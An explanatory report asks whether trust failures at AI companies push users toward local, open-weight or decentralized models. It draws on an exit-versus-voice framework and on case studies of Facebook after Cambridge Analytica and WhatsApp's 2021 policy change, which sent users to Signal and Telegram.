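# Do trust failures at AI companies push users toward local or decentralized models?

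## Trust failures, the places users can go, and the costs of leaving

Most people who use AI do so through a service that one company owns and runs. The company stores their conversations, decides what its model will do, and can change or withdraw the model at any time. Two companies have most of this business in the United States. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,999 AI assistant users, found that 58% used OpenAI's ChatGPT as their main assistant and 25% used Google's Gemini.

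The ordinary check on a company in that position is that its customers can leave. Where they go affects who will control advanced AI. If they move to another large company, a handful of firms stay in charge. If they move to models on their own machines, control spreads to many more people, but no company is in a position to notice when someone uses a model to do harm. If hardly anyone moves, a company loses little by breaking a promise.

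A trust failure is an event that gives users reason to think a provider misuses their data, breaks its promises, acts against their values or is unreliable. A privacy failure concerns what happens to users' words, for example when a company keeps chats it had promised to delete or trains its next model on them. In a values failure, the company does something its users find wrong, such as signing a military contract, though the product may be as good as before. A reliability failure changes the product or takes it away. A security failure gives an outsider access to users' data. One event can be several of these at once, as when a thief copies stored chats that the company should have erased. The kind of failure determines which alternatives would be a remedy. Switching to a competitor can help someone who objects to one company's politics, but it does little for someone who wants no company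 to hold their medical questions.

### Where an AI user can go

Users' options for moving depend on who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier providers, companies that build and serve the most capable models. They do not publish the weights of their leading models, so people can use these closed models only through services the companies run or approve. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

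| What the user does | Whose computers run the model | Who could see the prompts | Who can change or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and complains | The same provider's | The same provider | The same provider |
| Moves to a rival frontier provider | The rival's | The rival | The rival |
| Moves to a privacy-protecting cloud service | The service's | Nobody but the user, if the design works | The service |
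| Uses a hosted open-weight model | A hosting company's | The host, at least while it answers | The host, though other hosts can offer the same model |
| Self-hosts | Servers the organization owns or rents | The organization | The organization |
| Runs a local model | The user's own computer or phone | The user | The user |
| Joins a decentralized network | Those of many independent operators | Depends on the design; often some operators | No single party |

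A privacy-protecting cloud service runs the model on remote servers but uses encryption or special hardware to keep its own staff from reading users' data. Apple says it built Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, this way. Zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, is a weaker protection because the customer has to trust the provider to keep it. Self-hosting is mostly an option for companies, universities and governments, since it takes staff to run the servers. In a decentralized network, many independent operators run the service and no single owner controls it. The research project Petals applied this idea to AI by having volunteers each run part of a large model. A more familiar form is the federated social media service, such as Mastodon, in which separately run servers let their users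 reach one another.

People often confuse open-weight models with local ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models, but anyone who uses its app sends their prompts to its servers. Anyone who uses the same models through an American hosting company sends their prompts to that company instead. To keep prompts at home, a person has to download the weights and run the model there, and the largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. A local model can also be closed, like the small ones Apple and Google install on phones without publishing the weights. So a rise in the use of open-weight models does not by itself show that anyone has stopped sending data to a company.

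### Exit, voice and the things that hold people in place

Dissatisfied customers can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit in a 1970 book, or stay and press for change by complaining or protesting, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes them slow to leave. Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, later added some conditions that decide between exit and voice. If a firm's food begins to taste worse, its customers buy another brand. If the food turns out to be a health hazard, they are more likely to protest, because other people are at risk and taking part in a public cause can feel rewarding in itself. By that reasoning, a values failure at an AI company should lead to a good deal of protest as well as some departures.

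Hirschman also argued that exit can fail as a signal when several suppliers are equally unsatisfactory. Customers may shuttle between them, so each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and doesn't learn that anything is wrong. AI companies with similar data practices could trade dissatisfied users in the same way.

User protest has already worked once in AI, after a reliability failure. On August 6 and 7, 2025, OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours under #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% expressed dependence on it for work. Many users objected above all to having had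 no choice. Leaving ChatGPT would have done them little good, because GPT-4o was a closed model that no other company could offer. The posts came from a committed group of only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how most ChatGPT users felt about the change.

Hirschman originally treated exit as nearly costless unless loyalty stood in the way, and he later thought this too simple. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that a switching cost arises when a customer would have to repeat an investment in one seller to switch to another. For example, a customer who changes banks must move every standing payment, even if the new bank is better. A network effect is the gain in a service's value to each user as more people use it. A telephone is worth more when more people have one, and a better telephone that reaches nobody is worth nothing. One person can decide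 to bear a switching cost alone, but overcoming a network effect takes coordination, so a group of friends may all stay on a service that every one of them would like to quit. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe how such forces can lock a market into its early choices and hinder customers from changing supplier even when another has become more efficient.

Klemperer argues that strong network effects favor a technology with a single owner, such as Microsoft's, over an open one that nobody owns, such as Linux, because the owner has a reason to spend money on winning early customers. Open-weight models do have developers behind them, but a volunteer network usually has no one to pay for introductory offers.

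Defaults, the options users get without making a choice, strongly influence behavior. *Designing Consent* randomized website cookie banners and found that many people dismissed them without choosing anything, and that hiding an option behind extra clicks pushed people toward whatever was easier to reach. The assistant preinstalled on a phone has the same advantage.

Multihoming, finally, means using several competing services at once, as a shopper with two credit cards does. It makes leaving easier because the customer already has an alternative. It also makes leaving less necessary, since a customer annoyed with one card can move one kind of purchase to the other and keep both.

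### A condition for leaving

These forces fit into one inequality. A user leaves a provider for a given alternative when

**T + A > S + N**

where T is the loss of trust, A the alternative's advantage in quality and price, S the switching cost and N the network value the user gives up. All four can be thought of in dollars a month, with the one-time trouble of moving spread over the months the user expects to stay at the new place.

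The inequality is only an accounting device. T measures trust in the old provider relative to the new one, so it is zero if the user thinks the alternative would behave just as badly, however great the scandal. A can be negative. Suppose a scandal makes someone willing to pay $10 a month to be rid of a provider, but the free model that runs on their laptop is worth $15 a month less to them than their current service. The left side is then minus $5, and they stay even if moving takes no effort. If the alternative is a rival frontier provider of equal quality and price, which they trust as much as they once trusted the old one, the left side is the full $10. The same loss of trust can therefore send people to a competitor but almost nobody to a local model.

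For a chatbot, N should be far smaller than for a social network. A person who leaves Facebook loses touch with whoever stays, but a chatbot's answers don't depend on whether the user's friends have accounts. A chatbot's N is mostly indirect, coming from things like add-ons that outside developers write for a popular assistant, or a workspace that colleagues share. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI can cheaply reproduce large parts of such add-on catalogs, which would shrink N further.

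S also looks small at present, since every assistant accepts ordinary language and users have little to relearn. In a survey of 170 users reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% kept to a single platform. Most of those who had changed their main assistant had started with ChatGPT and moved to various competitors, though the numbers are tiny (18 of the 21 people who had moved to Gemini, for example, came from ChatGPT). The sample probably leaned toward enthusiasts. In Zou's larger sample, four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly sent different tasks to different ones. Software developers can move more easily still. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets them call many companies' models, commonly use several at once.

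Stored memory and connected tools may push S up again. Assistants increasingly keep a user's history and preferences, which a new assistant lacks. In the interviews behind *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one participant stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew how much he loved birds, and he did not want to teach another model. Hirschman had noticed the same thing among firms, which spend time and money training a supplier and would have to do so again with a new one. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that accumulated memory will concentrate the market, but less so where users have a right to take their history to a competitor. This prediction is theoretical, and the high rate of multihoming suggests that memory does not yet tie many people to one assistant. An assistant that can read a user's email, calendar and company files also has permissions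 and settings that someone must rebuild elsewhere. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that AI agents can do the labor of migration, so lock-in that consists only of labor will disappear, while lock-in that rests on context the user cannot export will last.

### What people say about privacy and what they do

T is the hardest term to measure because what people say about trust and privacy is a poor guide to what they do, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. Some of the best evidence comes from a field experiment by the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, which used a project that began in 2014 to get undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to try Bitcoin. According to Stanford News' *Pizza over privacy?* (2017), 3,108 students took part. Each chose one of four digital wallets, which differed in how well they protected the user from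 the government, the company or the public. The researchers also recorded how much each student said they cared about privacy.

The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and many students chose based on that order, often against their stated preference. Giving students more detail about each wallet's privacy made little difference. The researchers offered one group a free pizza in return for the email addresses of three friends, and an overwhelming majority accepted, whatever they had said about privacy. Students could also add encryption while setting up the wallet. About half began the extra steps, but only roughly a quarter of all the students finished them. In the published version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) conclude that "notice and choice", the policy of telling people about data practices and letting them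 decide, is unlikely to protect them.

The experiment does not directly test what happens after a scandal, because the students were choosing a new product with little at stake and nobody had just betrayed them. Stanford News reported Athey's view that consumers usually stick with a company even after it blunders and loses their data. Her reasons fit the inequality. Social media users go where their friends are (N), and the big email services have such similar policies that it is hard to see what users would gain by switching, which makes T small.

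Researchers disagree about what the gap means. If people do not really care, T is small and trust failures will never move many of them. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues instead, based on an online experiment, that people behave this way because they cannot tell how likely harm is. Zou's survey suggests the same for AI. More than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on them, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Users who knew their assistant's training policy had adopted 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, than those who did not, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more. These are correlations, though, and careful people may both read the policy and delete their history. The wallet experiment,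 which randomly assigned who got more information, found that information changed little. A trust failure might change behavior more than general information does, because it turns a vague risk into a definite event involving a named company, but that has to be shown case by case.

### Grading the evidence

Because saying is so far from doing, it matters a great deal which number a news report quotes after a scandal. The evidence forms a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

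1. **Stated intent.** People tell a pollster that they will leave, or post a hashtag. This costs nothing.
2. **Downloads.** People install an alternative or open an account with it. That is a real act, but it takes a minute and leaves the old account untouched.
3. **Activity after months.** Some of the newcomers still use the alternative once the news has faded. This separates a change of habit from curiosity.
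4. **Full departure.** People stop using the old service altogether. Companies seldom publish this figure, and multihoming hides it, since a person with both apps counts as a user of each.
5. **Change in market share.** The old provider's part of total use falls and stays down.

Changes in market share also need careful interpretation. In a growing market, a company's share can fall without any users leaving, because newcomers go elsewhere. Fradkin found that some AI model releases on OpenRouter mainly brought in new users, while others mainly took use away from competitors. Share depends on whether use is measured in people, revenue or tokens (the pieces of text by which companies bill), since a few automated programs can use more tokens than a great many people chatting. A share may drop in the month of a scandal because a rival released a better model that month, so the trend before the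 event is as important as the number after it.

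## Facebook after Cambridge Analytica, 2018

The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, is probably the best-known privacy failure at a consumer technology company. In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan created a personality quiz app on Facebook that 270,000 people installed. *Performing Platform Governance* explains that, under its terms, the app also collected data about their Facebook friends. In all, it gathered data on up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica used the data to build personality profiles and aim political advertisements at voters. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Facebook learned of the harvesting in late 2015 and banned the app, but did not tell users. In March 2018 The Guardian and The New York Times published a whistleblower's account of the harvesting. Facebook's share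 price fell 7% the next day, and the hashtag #DeleteFacebook spread.

Rex Huppke, a humorist at the Chicago Tribune, tweeted that part of him wanted Facebook to go down, but that he had no other way of knowing when his friends' and family's birthdays were. Most users had similar ties to friends and family on the site, so Facebook's case shows how people respond to a trust failure when leaving would mean giving up about as much network value as any service offers.

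### How many people left

Several pollsters asked Facebook users what they had done after the news. Techpinions surveyed 1,000 American users within a month (Morris, 2018, in *Survey*). *Facebook has lost 1.8m Aussie users since the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal* (Domanski) described a similar study by Pureprofile. In a larger poll at the end of April, Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,938 Facebook users (Firstpost, 2018), and The National reported the main results. Pew Research Center did the fieldwork for *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) in late May and June.

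Other figures came from measuring behavior. Tracy reported for the Daily Dot on comScore's estimates of online audiences, which Goldman Sachs had sent to its clients. The Guardian's *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests* (June 2019) reported the analytics firm Mixpanel's counts of what people did on Facebook. eMarketer's *Facebook Users and Advertisers Appear to Be Standing Pat* covered the first quarterly user counts that Facebook published after the scandal.

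| Who measured, and when | What they measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techpinions, April 2018 | What US users said they had done | 9% had deleted their account, 17% the phone app | Morris |
| Pureprofile, after the scandal | What Australian users said they had done | 12% had deleted their account | Domanski |
| Reuters/Ipsos, April 26–30, 2018 | How US users said their use had changed | Half no change, a quarter more, a quarter less or gone | The National |
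| Pew, May 29–June 11, 2018 | What US users said they had done in the past year | 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, 26% had deleted the phone app | Pew Research Center |
| comScore, April 2018 | Estimated US visitors | Up 7% on the year, to 188.6 million | Tracy |
| Mixpanel, from April 2018 to the following year | Likes, shares, posts and similar actions | Down almost 20% | The Guardian |
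| Facebook, first quarter of 2018 | Daily users in the US and Canada | 185 million, no change on the quarter | eMarketer |
| Facebook, year to March 2019 | Daily and monthly users | Both up | The Guardian |

### Why the figures disagree

Counts of Facebook users and counts of their activity can move in opposite directions, because an account can stay open for years while its owner uses it less and less. Suppose a woman deletes the Facebook app from her phone in April and stops posting, but still looks at the site on her laptop every Sunday. She would tell Pew that she had deleted the app and tell Ipsos that she used Facebook less, and Mixpanel's count of likes and posts would fall. comScore would still be right to include her among April's visitors, and Facebook would still be right to report her as a monthly user.

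Claims of mass deletion are harder to reconcile with the other evidence. If 9% of the 188.6 million Americans in comScore's estimate had deleted their accounts, Facebook would have lost about 17 million people in a few weeks. Abril (2019), in *Facebook Under Pressure to Show That Users Are Sticking Around Despite Scandals*, reported the investment firm Baird's estimate of 185 million daily users in North America in late 2018, the same number Facebook had given for early that year. New and returning users may have replaced some who left, but probably not 17 million. The headline figure of 1.8 million lost Australians was calculated as 12% of an estimated 15 million users, not by counting closed accounts. Some people who told a pollster they had deleted Facebook may have removed only the app, or deactivated an account they could later reopen. Three months after the news, eMarketer judged in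 *Changes to Facebook Advertising After Cambridge Analytica* that few users appeared to have deleted their profiles. However, Schlackl and colleagues mention market researchers who estimated that Facebook had lost 15 million US users while the company was reporting growth, so the question is not fully settled.

Pew's question covered the previous 12 months, and fewer than three of those came after the story broke. Some of the breaks and deletions therefore happened before most people had heard of Cambridge Analytica. Pew also surveyed only current users, which excluded anyone who had left permanently.

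Early reports that Facebook had escaped unharmed relied on equally weak evidence. The National quoted an analyst who was encouraged by a 13% annual rise in monthly users, but that figure covered a quarter that ended only about two weeks after the news. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64% of respondents used Facebook daily, down from 68% in late March (MercoPress, 2018). With a three-point margin of error, that four-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance, and the late-March poll was taken too late to show how people used Facebook before the scandal.

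The fall of almost 20% that Mixpanel measured is the strongest sign of damage, though it too starts from April 2018, after the news. Total actions dropped more than 10% within a month, recovered somewhat over the summer, and fell again in the autumn and winter. By then Facebook had new troubles, including a breach in September that affected 50 million accounts. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had also changed the news feed in 2018 to show people less viral video and clickbait, and DIGIT quoted his prediction that this would reduce some measures of engagement. Engagement had fallen much faster between 2015 and 2016, by almost a third, without a comparable scandal, according to research cited by The Conversation.

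Facebook lost about a million monthly users in Europe in the second quarter of 2018. Its finance chief, David Wehner, blamed the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect that May, according to The Week's *Why are so many Britons leaving Facebook?* Wehner had reason to prefer that explanation, but the timing makes it hard to rule out. The loss was small either way, since Facebook had more than two billion monthly users worldwide.

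### Why people stayed

*Should I Stay or Should I Leave?* (Brown, 2020) gives the most direct account of users' reasons, based on interviews with ten undergraduate and graduate students aged 18 to 29. All ten worried about their privacy. None had left Facebook permanently because of Cambridge Analytica, though several had stopped using it for a time or used it less, partly over privacy and partly for other social reasons. Many thought that using social media required handing over personal data. Someone who believes that has little reason to switch, because they would expect a competitor to require the same. Ten students are too few to show how common this view was, but their behavior matches the larger surveys, in which people cut back far more often than they quit.

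Most users did not want to pay for more privacy. In the Techpinions survey, 59% had no interest in a paid, ad-free Facebook with stricter privacy guarantees. Consumer Reports found that only one in ten Americans with an account would pay to stop Facebook from collecting their data for advertising, though more than seven in ten account holders said they had changed their online behavior after a privacy scandal. Changing a setting costs nothing, and Facebook had made its privacy controls easier to use.

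Schlackl and colleagues tested how much the lack of an alternative matters by asking 653 people to imagine belonging to SocialNet, a made-up network that had just leaked their data. Some read that most of their friends were only on SocialNet and that they had a lot of content there. Others read that their friends were spread over several networks. The first group's intention to keep using SocialNet was 1.21 points higher on a seven-point scale.

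They also trusted SocialNet more, by 0.45 points, although both groups had read the same breach notice. Schlackl and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes. In their account, people who feel unable to leave a service talk themselves into minding less. If they are right, the terms of the inequality are not independent, because difficulty leaving also reduces the loss of trust that might have pushed someone out. A simpler explanation is that a network full of one's friends is more pleasant to imagine, so participants may just have liked it better.

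Most users stayed and advertisers kept buying. Facebook's revenue in the first quarter of 2018 was 49% higher than a year before. The main penalty came instead from the US Federal Trade Commission, which later fined the company $5 billion over its privacy violations. In Hirschman's terms, voice (protest) did more than exit (leaving), since a whistleblower, newspapers and members of Congress put pressure on Facebook that its departing users did not.

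### Where the leavers went

Users who drifted away mostly went to other large social media companies, or to another part of the same one. *Why People Don't Use Facebook Anymore?* describes young people abandoning Facebook for Snapchat and Instagram. Facebook had owned Instagram since 2012 and also owned WhatsApp. Fortune (2018) reported Nielsen data from before the scandal in which time spent on Facebook's main site had fallen 5% over the year, even though it had 4% more users, while time per user on Instagram had risen 7%.

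Moving from Facebook to Instagram does not keep a user's data from the company, because Facebook owns both. T in the inequality is therefore zero for that move, at least for users who know who owns Instagram. People who made the move either did not know or had another reason, such as preferring photographs or having friends there. The company could keep the attention, data and advertising revenue of a user who left one app for the other.

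There is no good evidence of a noticeable move to decentralized services. Mastodon had been open to the public since 2016 and was free to join, but new users would have found few of their relatives there. The usage figures don't show people moving to it. Pollsters mostly asked whether users had left Facebook, not where they had gone, so the polls could have missed a small migration.

### The scandal and the existing decline

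Facebook was losing young users before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In surveys by the investment bank Piper Sandler, the share of American teenagers who used it at least once a month fell from about 60% in spring 2016 to 27% in fall 2021 (Fortune, 2021). Those two figures don't show whether the decline sped up in 2018. Measuring the scandal's effect would require knowing how many users would have left without it, and no published study cleanly establishes that.

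The closest attempt is *Privacy Concerns and Digital Engagement* (Kim, 2026), which uses a national survey of the same South Koreans, conducted every June. It compares 1,966 people who were using Facebook in June 2017 with 5,870 who were not, before and after the news. From 2018 to 2022, the first group's rate of Facebook use fell by 63 percentage points relative to the second group's. Their use of Instagram rose by 5 points.

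Much of the 63-point relative fall probably comes from how Kim formed the groups. Everyone in the first group used Facebook in 2017 and nobody in the second did, so use could only fall in the first and rise in the second. If 40% of the users lost interest over the following years and 20% of the non-users signed up, all for reasons unrelated to privacy, the comparison would show a relative fall of 60 points even though the scandal had no effect. The survey also has only one year of data from before March 2018, so it can't show whether the two groups were already on different paths. Kim warns against treating the results as clean causal estimates.

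This problem affects Kim's other measures less. People who used Facebook in 2017 became 9.9 points less likely than non-users to take part in online communities of any kind, and they posted in them less. Their stated concern about privacy fell slightly between 2017 and 2018. They may have become more cautious without reporting more concern. Alternatively, they could have differed from non-users in age and habits, and their behavior may have been changing for unrelated reasons.

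Schlackl and colleagues had a cleaner comparison for a narrower question, how users responded to learning that the app had taken their data. From April 9, 2018, Facebook told each user whether this had happened to them. The researchers surveyed 380 American users just before the notices went out and again about two weeks later, by which time 104 had learned that they were victims. Relative to the others, victims' intention to keep using Facebook fell by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale and their trust by 0.23, both small effects. In November, 183 of the original group answered again, and the researchers no longer found a reliable difference between victims and the rest.

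This experiment measures only the added effect of learning that one's own data was taken. Both groups had been reading about the scandal for three weeks when the first survey began, so the comparison misses any loss of trust they shared. The experiment also measures people's intentions to use Facebook rather than their actual use. Learning that their own data was taken made people slightly less inclined to use Facebook, and the effect had faded within about six months.

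## WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy and the rush to Signal and Telegram

On January 4, 2021, WhatsApp began showing users a notice about new terms of use and a new privacy policy. Anyone who did not accept by February 8 would lose access to their account. Facebook had owned WhatsApp since 2014, and many users took the notice to mean that Facebook would now see their messages. Between January 5 and 12, people downloaded the rival apps Signal and Telegram more than 33 million times.

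Leaving should have been easier for these users than it was for Facebook users in 2018, because Signal and Telegram were free, took a minute or two to install and did most of what WhatsApp did.

### What the notice changed

Facebook could not read WhatsApp messages before or after the notice because WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. Each phone keeps one key secret and publishes a matching key through the company's server. The two phones each combine their own secret key with the other's public key to produce the same shared key, which is never sent. The server passes along the scrambled text but has no key to read it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group critical of WhatsApp's data sharing, saw no reason to doubt the security of message contents.

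End-to-end encryption does not hide metadata, the record of who contacts whom, when, how often and from where. WhatsApp collected a good deal of it. *An Assembled Critique of WhatsApp's Updated Terms of Use and Privacy Policy* (Bhattacherjee, 2021) gives the example of two people who message each other late into the night and over weekends. Anyone who sees that pattern can guess that they are a couple without reading their messages.

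WhatsApp had been sharing some of this data with Facebook since 2016, when it briefly let existing users opt out. People who joined later never had the choice. According to Fortune (2021), the new text mainly removed the old wording about the opt-out and added information for business users. A business could now have Facebook store its chats with customers and could use those chats for its own marketing, including advertisements on Facebook.

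The fear that set off the rush was therefore mostly mistaken, but users had a real grievance. The notice drew attention to data sharing that had gone on for more than four years, and users had to accept the policy or leave. WhatsApp also explained the policy badly. Wojciech Wiewiorowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, called the announcement "extremely short" in an interview for DW's *WhatsApp controversy reveals data privacy fears* (2021).

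On January 15 Facebook postponed the deadline to May 15, blaming "confusion" and "misinformation" (Vanian, 2021, *WhatsApp delays privacy policy changes after users defect to rivals*). The threat of users leaving led Facebook to give them more time and a clearer explanation, but not to change the planned policy.

### The January surge

The analytics firm Sensor Tower counted 285,000 downloads of Signal in the week before the notice took hold and 17.8 million between January 5 and 12, about 62 times as many, DW reported. Telegram's downloads roughly doubled, from 7.6 million to 15.7 million. WhatsApp was still downloaded 10.6 million times at the height of the scandal, down from 12.7 million.

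In *Millions of Users Are Flooding Encrypted Apps After Social Media Purges*, Brown (2021) quoted a smaller figure of 7.5 million Signal installs from January 6 to 10, 43 times the previous week's count. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one covers only five days and ends while downloads were still climbing.

The WhatsApp notice was one of several causes. Facebook and Twitter had just banned Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, and Vanian thought Trump supporters looking for alternatives had probably driven much of the growth. Elon Musk also endorsed Signal on Twitter, and Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, retweeted him. But the head of marketing at Threema, a paid Swiss messaging app used mainly in German-speaking countries, told DW that it was getting ten times its usual daily downloads. American politics can hardly explain that increase,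 so the notice probably had a sizeable effect of its own.

*Narratives* (2022), a study of app reviews, found that discussion of privacy in reviews of WhatsApp and Telegram grew sharply that month. People also switched because their friends had. One reviewer wrote that "many of my friends have made the switch and I followed."

The figures for daily use were much less dramatic than those for downloads. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that Signal's monthly downloads had risen from about 1.2 million a year earlier to nearly 30 million by late January. It put Signal's daily users at 13 million and Telegram's at 46 million, against 570 million for WhatsApp, according to Roberts (2021), in *Signal and Telegram downloads surge, passing Facebook chat tools*. Signal's 13 million included daily users who had joined before January, so well under half of the month's downloads had led to daily use.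 Apptopia saw no significant decline at WhatsApp.

### How many people managed to move

Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose of Aarhus University in Denmark surveyed 1,525 WhatsApp users in four countries in February 2021, the month of the original deadline, and in May, the month of the postponed one. Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* reports that about 26% had wanted to move at least some of their communication to another app because of the new policy, that 74% of those had failed, and that 0.5% of all the users had uninstalled WhatsApp.

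| Outcome | Share of all 1,525 users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to move at least some communication | 26% | 396 |
| Wanted to move and failed | 19% | 293 |
| Wanted to move and succeeded | 7% | 103 |
| Uninstalled WhatsApp | 0.5% | 8 |

The 7% comes from multiplying the 26% who wanted to move by the 26% of them who succeeded (the two numbers match by chance). Someone who moved a single conversation to Signal could count as having succeeded. Only about one in 50 of those who had wanted to move removed WhatsApp altogether.

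This is much better evidence than a poll taken in the week of the news, because the researchers returned to the subject months later. It still relies on self-reports, and three months may be too short to catch slow departures. Because the survey of WhatsApp users began in February, it could also have missed people who deleted the app in January. Even if the true share of users who left were several times higher, it would still be small.

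If 0.5% of WhatsApp's two billion users had left, that would have been a barely noticeable loss for WhatsApp, but those ten million people would have nearly matched Signal's entire daily audience in February 2021. The headlines about Signal's record growth and Apptopia's finding that WhatsApp had not shrunk could therefore both be true.

### Why installing a second app was easy and leaving was hard

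A messaging app is useful only if one's contacts use it too. Suppose Ana installs Signal in January and persuades her sister and two friends to join her. She talks to them on Signal and to everyone else, including the parents of her daughter's classmates, on WhatsApp. Signal has gained a user, and Griggio and her colleagues would count Ana as a success, but she has moved only three conversations and kept her WhatsApp account. Her sister also still uses WhatsApp all day with other people, so some of the sisters' chats will probably move back there.

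Group chats are harder to move. If 26% of people want to switch and each decides independently, there is about a 7% chance that both people in a two-person chat want to, and roughly a one in 700,000 chance that all ten members of a family group do. The real odds are much better because friends resemble and persuade one another, but one reluctant member can still keep the whole group on WhatsApp.

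In the inequality for leaving, T + A > S + N, the network value N is by far the largest term for a messaging app. A user who installs a second app keeps all of that value. Ana can act on her distrust of WhatsApp by adding Signal without losing touch with anyone, so downloads can rise by a factor of 62 while almost nobody leaves WhatsApp. The natural result was multihoming, or using both apps.

The Aarhus researchers name two further obstacles. The apps have different features, so a group that relies on one only WhatsApp offers may not want to switch. Users also felt they were losing control over which contacts were on which app. Someone with contacts spread over three apps has to remember where to find each person, and the simplest solution is to go back to using WhatsApp for everyone.

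The obstacle is greatest where almost everyone uses WhatsApp. Manual do Usuário's *Is it possible to live without WhatsApp?* cites a survey of Brazilians over 16 in which up to 99.1% used WhatsApp, 39% used Telegram and 2% used Signal. Among Austrian teenagers, WhatsApp use rose from 91% in 2020 to 98% in 2021, the year of the scandal, then fell to 82% by 2026, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Youth Internet Monitor 2026* (2026). Most of that fall came in 2024, when YouTube's figure dropped just as steeply, so a change in the survey or in teenagers' general habits is a more likely cause than distrust of WhatsApp.

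Griggio and her colleagues concluded that messaging apps need interoperability, meaning that users of one app could message users of another, as people with different email providers already can. Ana could then leave WhatsApp without asking anyone to come with her.

### What people gained by moving

Moving a conversation from WhatsApp to Signal added little protection for the content of the messages. *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025) notes that WhatsApp adopted its own version of Signal's encryption protocol in 2016. Sandvik's *About Signal, spyware in Morocco, and Halloween candy* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Google researchers had used AI to prove that the protocol works as intended. The proof covers Signal's protocol, so it does not rule out mistakes in how another company builds it into an app.

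Moving to Signal mainly improved the privacy of users' metadata. Signal keeps only the dates when an account was created and last used, and those were all it could hand over when a US grand jury demanded user data in 2016. It also publishes the source code of its app and server, so experts can inspect both. A nonprofit foundation runs the service.

Many people who chose Telegram ended up with weaker protection than they had on WhatsApp, which could not read their messages. Telegram encrypts chats end to end only if the user starts a "secret chat". It stores ordinary chats on its own servers, so users have to trust the company not to read them. People who left WhatsApp because they feared Facebook could read their messages were therefore more exposed to that risk if they used Telegram's ordinary chats.

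DW's guide to the alternatives added to the confusion by describing Telegram as end-to-end encrypted without mentioning that users must turn the encryption on. *Social Media Journeys* (2025) found that people were still leaving WhatsApp for Telegram because they believed Telegram was more secure. *Narratives* compared the two companies' privacy policies and found that Telegram's reputation did not match its policy, which also allowed it to collect user data. People who lose trust in one service can therefore move to a worse one if they judge it by reputation.

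Few of these users switched to a decentralized service. Signal, Telegram and Threema are centralized, each run by a single organization. Within days, newcomers overloaded Signal's servers, and the service was down for most of a day. PhoneArena's *Signal weekly downloads surge 43 times after WhatsApp privacy policy change* reported that Signal had to add servers to cope. Because of Signal's encryption, users do not have to trust the foundation with their messages, but they do depend on it to keep the service running.

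### Signal since 2021

Later in 2021, Signal was losing a large part of the daily users it had gained in January, according to Statista's *Number of Signal app downloads worldwide*. Its next jump followed a reliability failure. Millions of new users joined Signal and Telegram when Facebook's services, including WhatsApp, went down in October 2021, Fortune reported. People who could not reach their friends had an immediate reason to install another app, but that reason disappeared once WhatsApp was working again.

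Growth then slowed. Downloads in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from more than 4.5 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the second, according to Statista.

Signal's surge in March 2025 came after a journalist revealed that senior US officials had accidentally added him to a Signal group chat about military strikes in Yemen, and had nothing to do with a failure at WhatsApp. Daily downloads rose from an average of 95,000 to 195,000 within two days, by the estimate in Appfigures' *Signal Proves No Publicity is Bad Publicity as Downloads Double* (2025). Appfigures called this almost an all-time high, but Apptopia had counted more than two million downloads a day at the peak in January 2021. US downloads had also risen by 11% on the day of Trump's inauguration and 17% the day after, according to Lee's *All Signals Point Up for App's Downloads and MAUs* (2025). Lee put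 Signal's total downloads since 2014 at 218 million, compared with 2.5 billion for Telegram.

Some groups have adopted Signal together because they particularly needed secrecy. The Intercept (2026) described how opponents of the federal immigration crackdown in Minneapolis used it in the winter of 2026 to track agents, often in newly formed groups. A new group has no old chat to abandon, so it avoids much of the difficulty Ana faced. Investigators nonetheless used Signal messages to build a case against protesters, 15 of whom faced charges by June. End-to-end encryption hides messages from the company that carries them, but not from group members or someone holding an unlocked phone.

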